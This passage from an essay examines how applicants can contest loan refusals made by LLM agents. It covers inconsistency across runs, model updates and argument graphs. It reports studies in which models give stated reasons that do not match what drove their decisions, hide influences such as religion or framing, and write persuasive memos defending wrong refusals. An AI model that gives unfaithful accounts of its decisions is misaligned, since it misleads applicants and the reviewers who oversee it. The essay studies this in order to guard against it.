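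where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. With three later agents that each preserve at most 80%, about half of what the first one passed on can reach the decision ($0.8^3 = 0.51$). Losing information is fine if it was irrelevant, and a good summary is supposed to lose some. The trouble is that nobody can tell afterwards whether it was irrelevant unless the bank kept it.

The bank therefore has to save what each agent received and passed on, with the source of every fact. A copy of the credit report isn't enough, since the mistake in Aisha's case happened when an agent ignored a different document. Much of this information is sensitive, so storing every chat creates a privacy risk. The bank could reduce this risk by restricting access to the records and deleting them after the deadline for a challenge.

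*Pramana* (2026) proposes records in which each reason for a refusal points to a source claim that software can recheck. The borrower and a government examiner could both rerun the check. For Aisha, this would confirm only that the credit report lists a car loan. She would still have to show that the report is wrong.

The record should also show how the agents were arranged. Han gave the same 32 financial cases to a single agent and to a chain of ten, all using the same small model with its randomness switched off. Each setup gave the same answers every time, but the two agreed on only 16 cases. A bank that adds an agent to its chain may therefore change its lending policy unintentionally.

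### The same file can get different answers

A scorecard always gives the same file the same score. LLMs usually pick each word partly at random, so running one twice on the same file can produce different decisions.

Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) measured this in hiring in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*. They had four models score 572 CVs seven times each against a fixed list of criteria, with nothing changed between runs. Two were LLMs (GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol), and two were "decision models" (JEV and Laya), which return probabilities for a set of possible answers and don't write text.

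| Model | Fit/unfit labels that differed from the CV's usual label | Usual top five missing from a run's top five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 5.6% | 29.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 18.3% |
| JEV | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| Laya | 0% | 0% |

The shortlist figures look alarming partly because of ties and partly because a small change in score can push someone out of a top five. Lending is more like the fit/unfit label, because each applicant faces a cutoff instead of competing for five places. Even so, if loan decisions varied as much as these CV labels, a lender using GPT-6.1 Sol on a million applications would give about 17,000 people a different answer from the one they would usually get.

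In other tests, the amount of variation ranged from almost none to a great deal. Han ran Claude Opus 5 on the 32 financial cases a total of 960 times, and only one run differed from the usual answer. The cases were constructed, and Han had turned off the model's extended reasoning, which may be why it varied so little. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) reports that GPT-OSS-120B was consistent only 12.5% of the time on financial tasks, while two much smaller models were perfectly consistent at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness.

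Lenders can't always choose a model's temperature. Claude Opus 5 rejects requests that specify one, and Ul Haq and colleagues found that the reasoning models they tested accept only the default.

A useless system can also be consistent. Han repeatedly ran 32 real credit applications through a three-billion-parameter Llama model at temperature zero, and it gave the same answer word for word each time. It approved all 32, including 12 that an ordinary statistical model had rejected. Nobody should base lending decisions on a model this small, but an auditor who checked only repeatability would have given it a perfect score.

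A refused applicant needs a count of how often the system refuses the same file. The problem resembles predictive multiplicity, in which similarly accurate models make different predictions about the same person. Here, though, the conflicting decisions all come from the bank's own model, so the bank can't reply that it trusts its model more than the others. Finding an occasional approval can take many runs. If the system would approve someone 5% of the time, seven runs have only a 30% chance of including an approval, and the bank would need 59 runs for a 95% chance.

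The bank also has to decide in advance how the count determines the outcome, for example by approving anyone whom most runs approve. Without such a rule, applicants can keep reapplying until a run approves them. Someone with a 40% chance of approval per run has a 92% chance of at least one approval in five attempts.

### The model may have changed since the refusal

Updating even a simple model can change some applicants' results. In one of Han's experiments, a lender retrains an ordinary credit model on more data and keeps the code and cutoffs the same. The two versions rank borrowers equally well, but 23 of 1,937 applicants, all already close to a cutoff, get a different result. The old version puts one applicant's risk at 0.5580, above the limit of 0.55, so the lender refuses them. With the new version, the same applicant's risk is 0.5488, and the lender refers them to a loan officer.

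If the bank has kept only the new version of the model, it can't reproduce that refusal, and any explanation it generates now will come from a version that didn't make the decision. With the old version, Han could change the applicant's inputs one at a time to check whether the stated reasons had led to the refusal.

Banks that rent a model from an AI company may be unable to keep the old version. Han ran the 32 financial cases on four releases of Claude Opus that came out over 185 days. The first two releases gave the same usual answers, but after that about 9% of the answers changed, always towards the more cautious option. Different cases changed in the third and fourth releases, so a bank couldn't have guessed which old decisions to recheck. A dispute as long as CK's in Vienna could span many such releases.

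Han advises saving everything needed to rerun a decision: the model itself, the data its tools returned, its settings, the messages between agents and the cutoffs in force. If the AI company won't allow that, the bank can run a model on its own computers or give the company's model less authority. This advice is reasonable, though Han acknowledges that keeping so much evidence takes storage and computing power and makes the system less flexible. The models a bank can keep unchanged may also be weaker than the ones it can rent, so it may have to choose between a better decision and one that applicants can check.

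### The stated reason may not be the real one

The reasoning that LLMs write out before they answer is often not "faithful", meaning that it doesn't accurately reflect how the model behaved in that case. So people can't rely on it as the explanation that the law requires.

The best evidence on lending comes from *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven LLMs as loan officers on 2,500 synthetic applications. The study's software generated factors that might matter, made pairs of applications that differed in one factor, and checked whether the decision changed and whether the model cited that factor. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence in the file gave them a minority religion, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision flipped. In one pair, the model treated the same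 debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in the version it refused and as outweighed by good credit in the one it approved.

Those models are from 2025, but newer ones have the same weakness. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on decisions about whether to halt a deployment. Changing how a report was framed reversed between half and four-fifths of a selected set of decisions, and the models acknowledged the framing in only 20% to 68% of cases.

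*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model can't get the answer without it. Adding up someone's debts from twelve bank statements might be that kind of task. But Arcuschin and colleagues point out that even necessary reasoning can leave out something that influenced the answer.

The remedy is to change the applicant's file and check whether the decision changes. If the bank says it refused Aisha for low savings, it should raise the savings figure in her file and rerun the case. It should also test factors that nobody mentioned. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes a model that picked the cartoon *Phineas and Ferb* from a list in 30 of 30 responses when it was listed first, and in 4 of 30 when it was listed last. So the bank should at least rerun the case with the applicant's documents in a different order.

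*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) tested models that match patients to clinical trials. When researchers edited a patient's record to remove the model's stated grounds for rejection, the best of the ordinary LLM methods changed its decision only 65.0% of the time. An unchanged decision doesn't prove that the stated grounds were made up, because the model may have had other grounds for rejecting the patient too.

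Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, has a good example of this from US public housing. A family has too many assets and also owns a suitable home, and either fact rules them out. The model tells them, correctly, that their assets are too high. They bring their assets under the limit, apply again and get another refusal because of the home. For the family to get anywhere, the explanation has to include something they can change from each independent reason. If $\Delta$ is the set of changeable facts it cites and $R_1, \dots, R_m$ are the sets of facts that each suffice for refusal, it must satisfy

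$$\Delta \cap R_i \neq \emptyset \quad \text{for every } i.$$

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that even the tests of faithfulness can conflict. One test keeps only the cited facts and checks whether they still produce the decision. Another deletes the cited facts and checks whether the decision changes. The explanation about the family's assets passes the first test but fails the second, because the home is still in the file after the deletion and the decision stays the same. A refused applicant mostly cares about the deletion test, since it is closer to what happens when they correct their file.

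### Aisha's refusal, run again

Aisha's bank refused her in March and gave low savings as the reason. She objects in June. The bank has kept the March version of its agents and everything they read, so it can test several changes by rerunning her case 20 times with each one. The numbers in this example are made up.

| What the bank changes | Approvals in 20 runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 |
| $10,000 more in savings | 3 |
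| Order of the documents | 2 |
| Her name, to a man's | 2 |
| Car loan removed | 15 |
| Car loan removed, three years of rent receipts added | 19 |
| Nothing, but using the June version | 9 |

The decision depended on Aisha's car loan, and the reason stated in the letter was almost useless to her. With more savings, the approvals rose from 2 to 3, which could easily be chance. If she had followed the letter, she would have spent months saving without improving her chances.

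If the bank's rule is to approve anyone whom most runs approve, 15 approvals out of 20 is enough. The true approval rate could still be anywhere from about 50% to 90%, and the bank could narrow that range with another hundred runs. The agents never saw Aisha's rent receipts. She needs a way to submit them, and the bank has to show them to the agents in full rather than summarize them.

The June version approves her more often, even with the wrong debt on file. The new version may just be more lenient, so this doesn't prove the March decision was a mistake. The result is still worth sharing with her, since she might do better to apply again.

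None of these runs can establish that Aisha paid off the loan. Someone has to check whether the letter from the car lender is genuine. That should be a reviewer who had no part in the refusal and can overrule the agents.

The whole table takes 140 runs. That would probably cost most lenders less than paying a loan officer for an hour, so expense is a poor reason not to produce it. A bank could still limit how many changes each applicant can ask for, as Huang and Grote propose.

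### Systems built for argument

Some researchers want to build a way to contest decisions into the system itself. In one design, an LLM writes arguments for and against a decision, gives each a starting strength between 0 and 1, and links them in a graph that shows which ones support or attack others. A fixed formula then calculates the result. A person who disagrees can attack an argument or add one, and the formula recalculates the result.

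One common formula works as follows. Let $v$ be a claim's starting strength, $s$ the strength of its support and $a$ the strength of the attack on it. The claim ends up at

$$v - v(a - s) \ \text{ if } a \geq s, \qquad v + (1 - v)(s - a) \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

Suppose the claim that Aisha will repay starts with a strength of 0.5. Her debts attack it with strength 0.8 and her savings support it with strength 0.6, so the claim falls to 0.40. Then she submits the car lender's letter, which attacks the argument about her debts with strength 0.9. That argument's strength drops from 0.8 to 0.08, and the claim that she will repay rises to 0.76.

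Here the graph itself produces the decision, so faithfulness is much less of a problem than with free text. The weak point is the source of the numbers. If an LLM gives her savings a weight of 0.6, an unstated factor may have influenced that number, and the bank would have to test the LLM with altered files, as it would any other.

*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) goes beyond earlier systems of this type, which handled yes-or-no questions and let people contest one case at a time. Its system uses general graphs, for example to recommend treatment for a brain cancer, and people can contest these graphs as well as individual cases. In lending, an applicant could then argue that savings should get 0.8 for everybody. Hardly any existing procedure allows such a challenge to the model itself. The bank would still decide whether to accept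 it, and the applicant would have no more evidence about other borrowers than before.

Lenders can't yet buy AI agents off the shelf whose reasoning people can inspect and revise. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026), which argues for such agents, lists problems that researchers still have to solve. One is that current systems tend to generate their arguments in one go, without refining them in discussion with a person.

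### Whether a more capable assessor helps the applicant

A capable AI system, unlike a scorecard, can take into account a fact nobody planned for. Yaojun, the vegan whose blood disorder makes the hospital's prediction wrong, has to hope that a human reviewer knows about thalassemia and iron. A good LLM can draw on information about both, and its questions could bring out his diagnosis in the first place. This may be the largest improvement that more capable AI offers people with overruling evidence.

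Applicants can use AI too. Someone with two jobs and poor English could have an AI assistant read the refusal letter, find the mistake and write the appeal, which would remove much of the advantage that confident and educated people have now. But baseless appeals become just as easy to write, as the CFPB has already found with complaints.

Arunkumar's results suggest how good the help might be. He had 20 LLMs explain refusals under seven sets of rules, including those for food assistance and student aid. When a refusal had several reasons, the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI gave an explanation that could lead to approval 92% to 99% of the time, compared with 23% to 70% for small open models. More capable models clearly did better, but even the leading ones averaged only 84% when there were four or more independent reasons.

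But those models were given the rules. When Arunkumar withheld them from Gemma-4-31B, the strongest open model, its success rate fell from 97% to 58%, and on public housing it fell from 100% to 15%. An assistant helping a refused borrower will nearly always lack the rules, because lenders don't publish their models. Access to the rules could easily matter more to applicants than a more capable assistant. The success rates are also generous, because an explanation counted as a success if some change to the facts it cited would work, even if it didn't suggest that change. When 13 of the models addressed the applicant directly, their advice worked as written only 8% to 56% of the time.

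It is worrying that a more capable system can argue well for a wrong decision. Claude Sonnet 4 gave sensible-sounding reasons for refusing an applicant and for approving the same finances. Claude Opus 5 deviated in only one run on Han's test cases, changing a clear approval to a referral because of a single missed payment. Han calls its rationale highly defensible, and a loan officer who saw only that rationale would have had no reason to object.

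Reviewers already tend to miss a model's worst errors, and a fluent memo defending the model's decision probably makes those errors harder to catch. Reviewers could guard against this by reading the applicant's evidence and writing down a provisional decision before they read the memo. It also helps to run the system on the same file many times and count the results. If it approves the file in eight of 20 runs, a reviewer can see that its decisions are inconsistent without having to rebut the memo.

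### Whether an AI may hear the appeal

In the EU, an AI can't be the only reviewer when someone uses their right to human intervention under the GDPR or the Consumer Credit Directive. American lenders don't have to offer a review, so those that do can use any reviewer, including an AI. California's wildfire rules don't seem to require a person to reconsider the score.

AI reviewers can read every page without tiring, and a lender could afford to have them thoroughly review every refused applicant's case. But how well they do depends heavily on the question they are asked. Arunkumar had three LLMs judge 2,800 explanations each. When asked whether the stated reasons were correct, they gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5, and those ratings barely separated the useful explanations from the useless ones. When asked whether acting on the explanation would get the request approved,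 GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97 at separating them, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, while another judge scored only 0.67. So a bank that asks its AI reviewer whether a refusal is well reasoned will probably be told that it is, even if the explanation is of no use to the applicant.

Independent review is hard to arrange because a second copy of the same model would share most of the first one's blind spots, and a different model may share many of them. Ul Haq and colleagues mention research in which JEV, which works quite differently from an LLM, made largely the same errors as LLM judges. A reviewer who gets new information from the applicant is more likely to reach a different answer than one who rereads the old file with a different model.

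A sensible compromise would let the AI grant appeals but not reject them. Suppose a bank gets 1,000 appeals, of which 400 are justified. The AI grants 320 of the justified ones and, by mistake, 30 of the others. People decide the remaining 650, so their workload falls by about a third. Those 650 include the 80 justified appeals that the AI missed. If the AI could also reject appeals, the same kind of system that first refused these 80 applicants would refuse them again. The bank makes up to 30 loans it shouldn't have, so it may want to let the AI grant appeals only for smaller loans.
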